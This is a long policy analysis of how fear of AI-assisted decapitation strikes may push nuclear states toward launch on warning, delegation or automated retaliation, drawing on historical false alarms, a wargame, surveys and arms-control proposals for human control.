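In a short statement on nuclear doctrine in January 2003, India's government said that only civilian political leaders could authorise retaliation, through a council headed by the prime minister. It added that ministers had approved alternate chains of command for retaliatory strikes "in all eventualities". This is devolution, a plan for losing the country's leaders, although India has never said who the successors are or where they would be.

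India also pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, except perhaps after a chemical or biological attack. In 2019 its defence minister said the pledge's future depended on circumstances. The pledge requires India to be able to order retaliation after absorbing a nuclear strike, so its need for surviving leaders comes from its own policy as much as from any new threat. There is no good public evidence that India has changed its launch arrangements in response to AI or the strikes on Iran. Its submarines may have changed them more, because a submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads, while India long kept most of its other warheads apart from their missiles.

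### The American option to launch under attack

The United States keeps its Cold War option to launch on warning, which officials now call "launch under attack". According to War on the Rocks, the usual justification is still that it would save the silo missiles. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration said the United States had this capability but did not rely on it for a credible response.

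The U.S. Department of Defense expects China to attack American command, communications and surveillance systems early in a war, using cyberattacks and weapons against satellites and their ground stations. In 2018 the first Trump administration warned that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack on American nuclear forces or their command or warning systems. Russia's own condition on attacks against command, published two years later, is very similar. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review used more general language.

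Most of the US money has gone into making nuclear command sturdier. In 2024 the Air Force awarded a contract worth about $13 billion for aircraft to replace the E-4B, and the Navy is buying a new aircraft to relay orders to submarines. The government still keeps secret whether any American officer has standing authority to retaliate if the president is dead.

### Disabling missiles before launch

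The United States also wants to stop enemy missiles before they take off, which planners call "left-of-launch" because it happens to the left of the launch on a timeline. An attacker could bomb the launcher, jam its communications, sabotage its parts or use malicious software to stop it from firing. In 2014 the heads of the US Army and Navy urged the defence secretary to use such methods more, because shooting down missiles one by one was too expensive. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Barack Obama had ordered cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Many North Korean tests failed in those years, but bad engineering could also have been the cause.

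Left-of-launch plans became part of a much larger project in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome. The plan includes satellites to track missiles, interceptors in orbit to hit them soon after take-off, and more interceptors on the ground. Trump's order also calls for ways to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch" and for a "custody layer" of satellites, which the US Space Development Agency designed to keep continuous watch on mobile targets such as missile launchers. AI-assisted tracking would need that kind of data.

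In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called the project "deeply destabilizing" and objected in particular to its plans to destroy missiles, and the infrastructure behind them, before launch. In its November white paper, China accused the United States of "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense on purpose", as the Arms Control Association reports. Russia's 2024 policy lists missile defences, accurate conventional weapons and strike systems in space among the military risks that its nuclear forces are meant to counter.

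These complaints make sense, although they also help Russia and China justify their own weapons, and both countries have missile defences themselves. A missile shield that could not stop a full retaliation might stop the few missiles left after a first strike. Suppose that each incoming warhead has an independent 80% chance of being shot down. If China fires 100 warheads, about 20 will get through. If a first strike leaves it with three missiles, as in the CSIS model, and each carries one warhead, the shield has about a 51% chance of stopping all of them. An attack on command posts would help the shield in the same way if it left a few isolated crews to fire on their own instead of the whole force firing together.

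Left-of-launch attacks are also more directly connected to decapitation. The order to launch passes through the nuclear command system, so attacking that system is one of the most efficient ways to stop many missiles at once. The defender would have trouble telling whether software hidden in its communications was meant to block a launch in an emergency or to prepare for a first strike, since the attacker might need to plant it years in advance in either case. Russian or Chinese officials can therefore see it as preparation for a first strike even when American officials sincerely call it defence.

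### Which states chose what, and why

| State | Faster launch | Delegation or succession | Sturdier command | Evidence that fear for command was the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Old option, extended in 2024 to massive attacks by aircraft, cruise missiles and drones | Officially the president decides, with Perimeter as a back-up | New protected command post | Strong for the condition on attacks on command, weak for the 2024 changes |
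| China | Probably on the way | No sign of it | Very large complex near Beijing | Moderate for the complex, weak for launch on warning |
| Pakistan | None known | Officials deny it, critics doubt them | Many underground sites, by an Indian account | Strong that the fear exists, weak that it caused the 2025 reforms |
| India | None declared | Alternate chains of command since 2003 | Little public information | Moderate, because the plan covers the loss of leaders |
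| United States | Old option, which officials say they don't rely on | Secret | New command and relay aircraft | Strong for the aircraft, weak for launch under attack |

Geography partly explains this pattern. Launch on warning is most useful to a state that has many missiles in silos, expensive sensors and an enemy whose missiles take half an hour to arrive. Russia, China and the United States fit that description. A ballistic missile could travel from Pakistan to Delhi in less than ten minutes, so neither India nor Pakistan could gain much from satellites that took three or four minutes to give warning. Both have more reason to arrange for someone else to give the launch order.

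Leaders' trust in their officers also affects the choice. Launching on warning suits a ruler who keeps dismissing his generals, because he doesn't have to share the decision with them. Distrust of officers would help explain why Russia's public policy stresses central control and why Indian governments have kept the decision with civilians. Hardening command posts avoids the problems of both delegation and launch on warning, so every state that can afford it favors it.

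None of the five governments has publicly cited AI-assisted targeting as the reason for a change in who can launch or when. Most of the measures described here came before Israel's first strikes on Iranian commanders in June 2025, and Pakistan's later reforms have better explanations. AI may be adding to fears these governments already had, but there is little evidence that it has changed their launch postures.

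That evidence probably understates how much launch authority has been delegated. Satellites can photograph silos, radars and a construction site outside Beijing, but not a letter in a general's safe. Eisenhower's advance orders stayed secret for decades. If Pakistan or Russia gave similar orders after watching the attacks on Iran's leaders, outsiders would probably not know yet.

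## Do these postures raise the risk of mistaken or early use?

Delegating launch authority, automating retaliation and preparing to launch on warning probably all make a mistaken nuclear launch more likely, but nobody can say by how much. No government has fired a nuclear weapon at an enemy by mistake, so the evidence comes from false alarms, a wargame with 580 players, and surveys of British citizens and legislators. Officers caught every known false alarm, usually when tensions were low and they had good evidence that the warning was wrong. In the wargame, the only teams that used nuclear weapons held a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's command system. Having a vulnerable command system did not by itself lead any team to use them.

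### The American computer errors

American duty officers often dealt with doubtful warnings. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might threaten North America, or about one every four days. Officers held another 3,703 routine conferences about matters such as natural heat sources and sensor changes. Four incidents led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior officers. The next step, a "missile attack conference", would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

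The most famous of the four incidents happened on 9 November 1979, when somebody accidentally fed a simulated Soviet attack into the live computer at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. In a report to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown said officers at other command posts noticed problems within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers ruled out an attack in less than six minutes. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, but Brown said no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

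Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) gives a more frightening version, in which the computers showed 2,200 missiles and bomber and missile forces went on full alert. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at 3 a.m. and was a minute away from recommending retaliation. Brown had reasons to reassure the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the alarm and is probably more reliable on the numbers and the alert. The call to Brzezinski may have come during a different alarm, in June 1980, which began at 2.26 a.m. and at one point showed 2,020 missiles.

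A faulty chip caused that later alarm. NORAD checked its lines by constantly sending the other command posts messages formatted like real warnings, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some zeros with twos. On 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command in Omaha showed two missiles, then 200, then 2,020. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and soon after 220 that had supposedly already landed, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

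NORAD's own screens showed nothing unusual, and its staff could not see what they were sending out. Officers at all the command posts soon decided the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts were seeing different figures. But in less than two minutes, Strategic Air Command had already ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. According to Hart and Goldwater, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because the alert procedure was still running. The alarm lasted about 32 minutes. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for it, and the bomber crews started their engines again in an alert that lasted 17 minutes.

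None of these alarms was a real test of launch on warning. The option had been in the American war plan since October 1979, but nobody asked Carter to use it. The officers could also check the alarms easily, because the sensors were accurate and the errors came only from the computers behind them.

In October 1979, a radar station at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook an object falling from space for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. This was apparently the alarm that led the Pentagon to telephone Carter's aide William Odom. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* reports that Odom told Brzezinski the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the remaining "four or five minutes".

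Brown became less confident as the errors continued. He told Carter in November 1979 that the way people had handled the alarm was reassuring. By June 1980 he thought the situation was "very serious", and he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

### The Soviet satellites and the Norwegian rocket

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated an American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at their control centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he did not expect the United States to start a war with only five missiles, and did not fully trust the new system. He had to decide before ground radars could have detected any missiles. The radars then showed nothing, and the scare ended in less than half an hour. Investigators blamed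 sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Relations were very bad that month. A Soviet fighter had recently shot down a South Korean airliner, and the first Pershing II missiles were due in West Germany within weeks. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if Petrov had reported an attack. But under the procedure Podvig describes, they could have sent a preliminary command and waited for explosions. The alarm tested one officer's judgement but not how the leaders would have responded to a report of an attack.

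A false alarm on 25 January 1995 did reach Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin. A Russian radar detected a rocket rising from northern Norway that looked much like an American submarine missile but was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. Within minutes, officers tracking the rocket could see that it was not heading for Russia, and it fell into the sea about 24 minutes after launch. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

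This is the closest known case to a real test of launch on warning, but it was a weak test because Yeltsin faced a single rocket at a time of fairly good relations with the West. Specialists also disagree about how seriously Russian officers took the warning, and Yeltsin may have wanted to look in command while his war in Chechnya was going badly.

The Norwegian case also shows a limit of checking one sensor against another. A second sensor can expose a computer fault or a false signal caused by light, but it would have confirmed that the Norwegian rocket was there. The Americans had a similar problem in March 1980, when Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Sensors would also correctly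 detect a conventional missile heading for a leadership bunker, but they could not show what the people who fired it intended.

### Judgement under time pressure

People did well in all these cases, and a system that launched on the first computer warning could have caused a disaster in several of them. But it helped that most of the officers could compare two sources of data and that few of the Americans expected a war. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that low tension in November 1979 made people sceptical from the start. In the threshold model described earlier, a leader who would dismiss an alarm in peacetime could launch on the same alarm in a severe crisis.

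One of the few known alarms during a nuclear crisis occurred in October 1962, while the United States and the Soviet Union were confronting each other over Cuba. A bear climbed the fence of a base in Minnesota and set off a sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, the wrong bell rang, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters had started toward the runway when an officer stopped them.

Having time to check also helped. During the November 1979 false alarm, officials took almost six minutes to reach a verdict, although the first doubts came much sooner. A Soviet submarine attack might have reached American command in three and a half minutes. A government determined to launch before losing its command posts might therefore have had to act before anyone had ruled out an error. Time magazine reported that Brown assured Carter in 1980 that there was no chance of anyone taking an irretrievable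 step on ambiguous computer data. That assurance was reasonable for a system in which people had time to resolve the ambiguity.

Officers also learn which warnings to distrust. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a 2026 interview in Texas National Security Review, Jacquelyn Schneider recalls her first job as an air force lieutenant in South Korea, watching a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. When something appeared to be moving south, a more experienced colleague told her that certain sensors often malfunctioned in that way at that time of day. She could ignore one part of the picture and still trust the rest. She thinks that today, when software combines data from many sensors, she would have to believe all of it or none of it.

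Sceptical officers may also dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether the crews who handled the 1980 errors so well could have dealt with real missiles arriving just after a burst of false data. An enemy planning to attack nuclear command would have good reason to send false data first.

### Why the lack of accidents proves little

The world has gone about fifty years since launch on warning became practical without an accidental nuclear war. That rules out a very high risk, but it says little about smaller ones. If the chance of an accident is the same every year, the chance of getting through fifty years without one is:

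| Yearly risk of accidental nuclear war | Chance of fifty years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

If the yearly risk were 10%, fifty years without an accident would be very unlikely. But such a record is only about 1.6 times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.01% as at 1%, so it is weak evidence for the lower figure. The difference matters because a yearly risk of 1% means a 39% chance of an accident in the next fifty years. The record is also biased towards safe outcomes, since a false alarm that ended in a large nuclear war would have left few people to study it.

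The risk varies from year to year and is probably concentrated in rare weeks of severe crisis. The United States had four threat assessment conferences in about 18 months. At that rate, the chance that at least one would fall by coincidence within a given two-week crisis is about 10%. Those 18 months may have been unusually bad, but a crisis could also raise the rate, because the armed forces would be moving, crews would be nervous, and the enemy might be interfering with the sensors.

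There is even less evidence about delegated and automatic retaliation. American commanders held advance authority to retaliate for decades without misusing it, but the conditions for using it never arose. Perimeter has never been needed in a war either. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation is only four years old, and even if the risk of an accident were 10% a year, there would be about a two-in-three chance of having seen none so far. The closest to a real test was Iran's conventional retaliation in 2026, if its units were firing on advance orders. Iran's government then had to explain to neighbouring countries why its forces were hitting them.

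Schneider finds history more reassuring. She notes that there are very few examples of wars of any kind starting by accident or through unintended escalation, and thinks deliberate escalation is more likely. Her best evidence comes from a wargame.

### The 580-player wargame

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested how people react when nuclear command looks vulnerable. Over about two years, they ran the same three-hour game with 580 players in 115 teams, both online and at places including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

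Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country facing an equally strong rival. In the first scenario, the rival stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and took over the region. In the second, it invaded the team's country, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably cut the rival off from its nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the rival had such a weapon against them. Others were in both situations, or neither.

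| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None provided | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% did in the second, although 81% put their nuclear forces on alert. Many players were determined to avoid nuclear war. One player acting as head of state reported that the cabinet had "overruled and impeached" them for wanting to use the arsenal.

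Teams showed little sign of striking first out of fear of losing command. In the written plans, no team cited its own vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

The exploit had the opposite effect, and every team that used nuclear weapons had one. If the four groups were about the same size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, and the chance that all nine would have an exploit if it made no difference is about 1 in 500. The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the rival's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on its command. Nineteen of those 39 also included other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. More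 than 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

Schneider and colleagues describe this as overconfidence. The cards describing the exploit and the vulnerability used almost the same cautious language, but players tended to trust their own weapon and play down the rival's. In the later interview, Schneider said she had expected uncertainty to be the main path to war but now thought confidence was more dangerous.

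Some vulnerable teams responded by delegating or automating retaliation. One team gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate for a nuclear attack or for a successful attack on nuclear command, and planned to tell the rival. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Schneider and colleagues say that "many teams" chose delegation or automation but don't give a count, so the game shows that the temptation exists but not how common it is.

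The game also ended before any team had to operate under these arrangements. Each team made one plan per scenario, with no live opponent, and no commander received a false report. The results support the claim that fear for the survival of command can lead to looser control, but the game didn't test whether looser control leads to mistakes. The researchers' warning about accidents relies on earlier work, including political scientist Scott Sagan's research on alerts and pre-delegation.

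### Would bombs have the same effect?

The vulnerable teams' restraint may not carry over well to physical attacks on command posts. The researchers had told these teams that the rival could cut off their ability to launch, and one player explained why they didn't use nuclear weapons by saying, "we didn't think we'd be able to". A leader who expects his command post to be bombed knows that he can still launch before the attack. This gives him a stronger reason to act early than the players had, and that incentive is what worried Steinbruner.

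The players were also in no personal danger. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reviews evidence that cyberattacks rarely make crises more violent, perhaps because they provoke less emotion than open force. An air strike that had just killed half the cabinet would provoke strong emotion. The teams had time to talk and never had to choose between launching and waiting after a report of incoming missiles, so the game provides almost no evidence about launch on warning.

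The two countries in the game were equally strong, and each had missiles, submarines and bombers. A weaker state with two or three bunkers might behave differently. The sample was also small. If about 28 teams had only the vulnerability, then even with none of them using nuclear weapons, the true rate of nuclear use among such teams could plausibly be as high as 10%.

The danger of overconfidence probably carries over better. An air force that believes its AI has located every enemy command post would be in much the same position as a team with a cyber exploit, and might be just as slow to doubt its advantage. But many players liked the cyber weapon because they thought it was covert and less escalatory, and bombing a leader is neither. Real governments might therefore be slower to use such an advantage than the players were.

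The finding on delegation is the one most likely to apply to physical attacks too, because a missile crew that can't receive orders needs its own authority to fire, whether a hacker cut the link or a bomb destroyed the command post.

### Surveys about automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz instead studied how people respond when an enemy threatens them with automated nuclear launch. They asked British citizens and members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin first gave NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or aircraft against his forces there. He then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Each citizen saw one version, and the MPs saw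 both in random order.

| Effect of automating the explicit threat | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed more likely to be carried out | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference (0.6 points) |
| Reduced support for defying it | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Made an accidental launch seem likelier | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

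The second survey of citizens was a harder test, because the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The result for MPs is the most relevant to government policy and also the oddest, because automation made them less willing to defy Russia but no more inclined to believe Russia would carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Nine points in a sample of 117 is only 10 or 11 people. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

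These results bear only indirectly on the risk of a mistaken launch. If an automated threat deters attacks on nuclear command, it removes one cause of nuclear war, but the scenario involved a threat supporting an invasion and made clear that the system was real and switched on. The surveys also measured people's beliefs about accidents. The MPs put the risk that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake at 28% with automation and 26% without it, but they had no way of knowing whether either figure was realistic.

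Making the threat explicit affected the MPs more than automating it. Moving from a vague warning to an explicit threat under Putin's control raised their estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 3.6 points, and automation added about half a point more. The explicit threat also reduced their willingness to defy Russia by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automation reduced it by a further 0.18. If leaders elsewhere would react the same way, a government that fears for its command posts could get most of the deterrent effect by stating clearly how it would respond, without letting a machine decide when to launch.

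## Proposals to reduce the pressure, and their limits

Most nuclear-armed governments now say that humans will keep control of nuclear launches, but this does little to help a leader who fears a conventional strike on his command post. Pledges not to attack nuclear command, separate communications for nuclear forces and an end to launch on warning would help him more. Rivals could not easily check most of these measures, and some would deprive an attacker of a military advantage. A government does not need anyone else's agreement to make its own command harder to destroy, though poor states and distrustful rulers would find that difficult.

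### Pledges not to attack nuclear command

In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, proposed that the United States, China and Russia promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems, according to Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018). If leaders believed such a pledge, they would have less reason to fear losing command. American and Russian non-governmental experts worked out a more detailed version, published in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023). It would bar each country from hacking into the other's nuclear command and warning systems, even to spy. Any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent would need approval from the same officials who can order nuclear use.

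The ban covers spying because a hacker who breaks in to spy can usually do damage too, and the victim can't tell which he intends. But Levite and his American and Chinese co-authors point out that governments have good reasons to want this access, since it can warn them of an attack or reassure them that none is coming. The experts reply that intelligence gained this way is unlikely to be decisive, though intelligence agencies would probably disagree. The ban would also require the United States to give up some of its "left-of-launch" plans.

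Other proposals cover physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. Iore (2025), in *Attacking the Brain*, suggests a treaty to protect early-warning radars, command networks and key personnel, but thinks distrust makes a binding one impossible for now. Crawford (2026), in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, instead drafts a non-binding code of 15 rules. Under one rule, the high command of a nuclear-armed state should not be attacked. Another rules out attacking nuclear command in reprisal. The code would not have protected Iran's Ali Khamenei, because Iran has no nuclear weapons.

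The American and Russian experts concede that verification "may be very difficult, or even impossible". Bombing a protected bunker would be an obvious violation, but it would be detected only after the promise had been broken. Perkovich and Levite (2021), in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, argue that China and the United States need not wait for each other to show restraint, because restraint by either would make an accidental nuclear war less likely. This is a good argument where accidents are concerned, but it doesn't solve the problem of a deliberate surprise attack, because a leader who expects one won't trust the attacker's promise.

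Even an attacker that sincerely wants to spare nuclear command posts has to know where they are. India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear facilities every January under a 1988 agreement not to attack them, but a rival could use a list of secret command bunkers to choose targets. Iore notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates goods with both military and civilian uses. But that convention relies on inspectors, and no government is likely to let a rival's inspectors into its nuclear bunkers.

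### Separating nuclear from conventional command

Keeping nuclear communications separate from conventional ones would let an enemy fight a conventional war without cutting nuclear links by accident. Crawford's code calls for dedicated nuclear systems, and the American and Russian experts also propose reducing links to civilian infrastructure and navigation satellites. A state can do this alone, but its rival can't easily confirm that a cable carries only nuclear messages.

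The United States is moving away from separating conventional and nuclear command. Levite and his co-authors cite US defence officials who expect a planned network joining all the armed services to be "intertwined" with nuclear command. They add that China may already use one command system for its conventional and nuclear missiles.

The experts accept that complete separation would be expensive, and suggest that each country separate what it can as it replaces old equipment. A more serious problem is that separation shows a deliberate attacker what to hit. Jacquelyn Schneider's analysis of networks suggests that a nuclear-only system with a few large hubs would be the most tempting target. A state could add nodes and routes in response, but this would cost even more. It still could not separate the leader, who usually commands both nuclear and conventional forces.

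### Sparing leaders in a conventional war

An attacker could also leave leaders and their bunkers off its target lists. This would remove one of the dangers Press sees in the American habit of opening wars by striking the enemy's command. Iore's treaty and Crawford's code would both require something like this, but nobody could verify compliance before a war, because the same missiles can hit barracks or bunkers.

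A government such as South Korea's might refuse because it relies partly on threatening Kim Jong Un. It could still threaten to kill him after a nuclear attack while giving up its plans for a pre-emptive strike, the plans that put the most pressure on him to act early. Kim might not believe it had given them up, since the same missiles serve both purposes. Iran was firing back within a day of Khamenei's death, which also weakens the military case for killing leaders early.

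A smaller step would be to extend the experts' approval rule from hacking to conventional strikes, so that only a president could authorise one near nuclear command. That might catch a planner's mistake, but it would not stop a president who wanted the strike.

### Command that lets a state wait

Safer command would reduce the pressure to launch quickly, whatever the enemy promised. Agreed succession can help for the same reason. In the earlier model of launch on warning, a leader with a 30% chance of surviving to order retaliation would launch if he was about 93.5% sure of an attack. Suppose he names successors in other places, each with the same independent chance of surviving:

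| Who could order retaliation | Chance that at least one survives | How sure of an attack the leader must be to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Leader only | 30% | 93.5% |
| Leader and one successor | 51% | 95.3% |
| Leader and three successors | 76% | 97.7% |

A leader with three successors would accept about a 1 in 43 chance of a mistaken launch, down from about 1 in 15. Having successors avoids much of the risk of pre-delegation because they have no authority while the leader is alive, but someone still has to establish that the leader is dead.

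Crawford would also require two people to agree on every launch decision. If two of the four had to survive, the chance of being able to retaliate would drop from 76% to about 35%, little better than with the leader alone. A government could avoid this by pairing each successor with a second officer in the same bunker, where an attack would probably kill both or neither.

A rival doesn't have to verify any of this, though it may see a huge new bunker as preparation for fighting a nuclear war. Supporters can reply that a bunker can't destroy anything and makes no difference to a rival that has no plans to attack it. Objections based on cost and fear of a coup are harder to answer, especially in North Korea.

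A surviving successor also needs a way to negotiate. The American and Russian experts warn that the existing links between the two countries' risk-reduction centres would not survive to connect their leaders in a nuclear crisis. Crawford recommends a hardened hotline among all nuclear-armed states.

### Giving up launch on warning

If every government waited for a nuclear explosion before launching, a false alarm alone could not start a nuclear war. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, calls on nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that has long supported such limits.

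A promise alone would be impossible to check. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but crews could restore the targets within minutes. Inspectors could check a physical change, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, and it would take much longer to reverse.

The main objection to removing warheads from silo-based missiles is that it would make the silos more inviting targets, as Harold Brown argued in the 1970s. In a crisis, both sides might also race to put the warheads back. The United States can answer the main objection well because its submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos. China would find this harder, since a first strike might leave it with very few intercontinental missiles.

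Surviving submarines still need an order to fire. A government that gave up launch on warning while its command posts remained exposed might pre-delegate authority instead, which would replace one risk of mistaken launch with another. Strengthening command first would be safer.

Sharing warning data would be a more modest step. In June 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange data on missile launches around the clock. It never opened, because the two governments could not settle disputes over taxes and liability, and Russia objected to American missile defences. The experts propose an online version that China could join. Such an exchange might have helped in 1995, when Norway's notice of a scientific rocket launch failed to reach the Russian radar crew. But an attacker could supply false data, so officers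 could use the exchange only as one check among several.

### What a promise of human control covers

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Two months earlier, China had not joined about 60 countries in a broader non-binding pledge at a summit in Seoul, as GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records several later statements:

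| Government | What it said |
|---|---|
| China, November 2025 | Humans must take ultimate responsibility, and relevant weapons must be under human control |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons |
| United States, May 2026 | A human will stay "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use |

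In 2022, Britain and France made a commitment similar to the American one, and Pakistan says it supports the principle. The list does not include North Korea or Israel.

The newest statement is broader. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed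 to renounce one.

None of these proposals would stop an air force from using AI to find a rival's command bunker. The nuclear promises limit only how a state launches its own nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement also covers conventional strikes, but a general could satisfy it by approving an AI-generated target. The American commander in the Iran war said that people always made the final decision to shoot, but this did not make the victims any safer. The promises also permit launch on warning and pre-delegation, because a human, whether a president or a colonel, would still decide to launch.

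A government that fears decapitation has reason to resist even this much, because it may want a system that works when no leader is left to exercise control. War on the Rocks describes Russia's Perimeter as such a failsafe. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with former American officials, presents Russia as needing an automated chain of command, unlike the United States. Promising never to automate retaliation could also weaken a threat the government wants its enemies to believe.

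AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* counters that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to hand such decisions to anyone or anything else. That may be true while a ruler is alive, but he could still want a machine to act after his death. Russia's wording allows for this, because Russia can say that humans play the decisive role if leaders switch Perimeter on and an officer sends the order.

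### Turning the promise into safeguards

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The safeguards Kimball suggested in July were to physically disconnect AI warning software from launch authority, keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets, and have governments report regularly to an international group of experts.

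Software can largely shape a decision that people formally make. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* notes that AI already supports intelligence analysis and targeting, so it could affect how leaders interpret a warning. The paper calls for regular, independent reviews of each country's nuclear systems. A government can order such a review without consulting its rivals, though it would probably keep the results secret from them.

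Another proposal, published in War on the Rocks, would set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. Each state could choose its own technology, but nobody could measure compliance directly. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without an accident, so governments would have to rely on calculations like those Nancy Leveson distrusts.

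Perry World House began a project in November to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. It argues that agreements can keep pace with AI because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. American policy may test that argument. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to adopt advanced AI faster while respecting the chain of command.

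These safeguards mostly concern a state's own nuclear systems. Su and colleagues come closer to addressing decapitation by suggesting that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. Continuous tracking of mobile command posts would be an obvious example. But the same software can track conventional missile launchers, so a government would be reluctant to give it up and could easily hide its purpose.

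### Using AI to gain time

AI can give leaders more time only by detecting attacks and checking warnings faster, because it can't slow down a missile. During the false alarm of November 1979, American officers took almost six minutes to rule out an attack. Software that did this in one minute could give leaders up to five more minutes to decide, out of the roughly 12 before missiles from a nearby submarine arrived.

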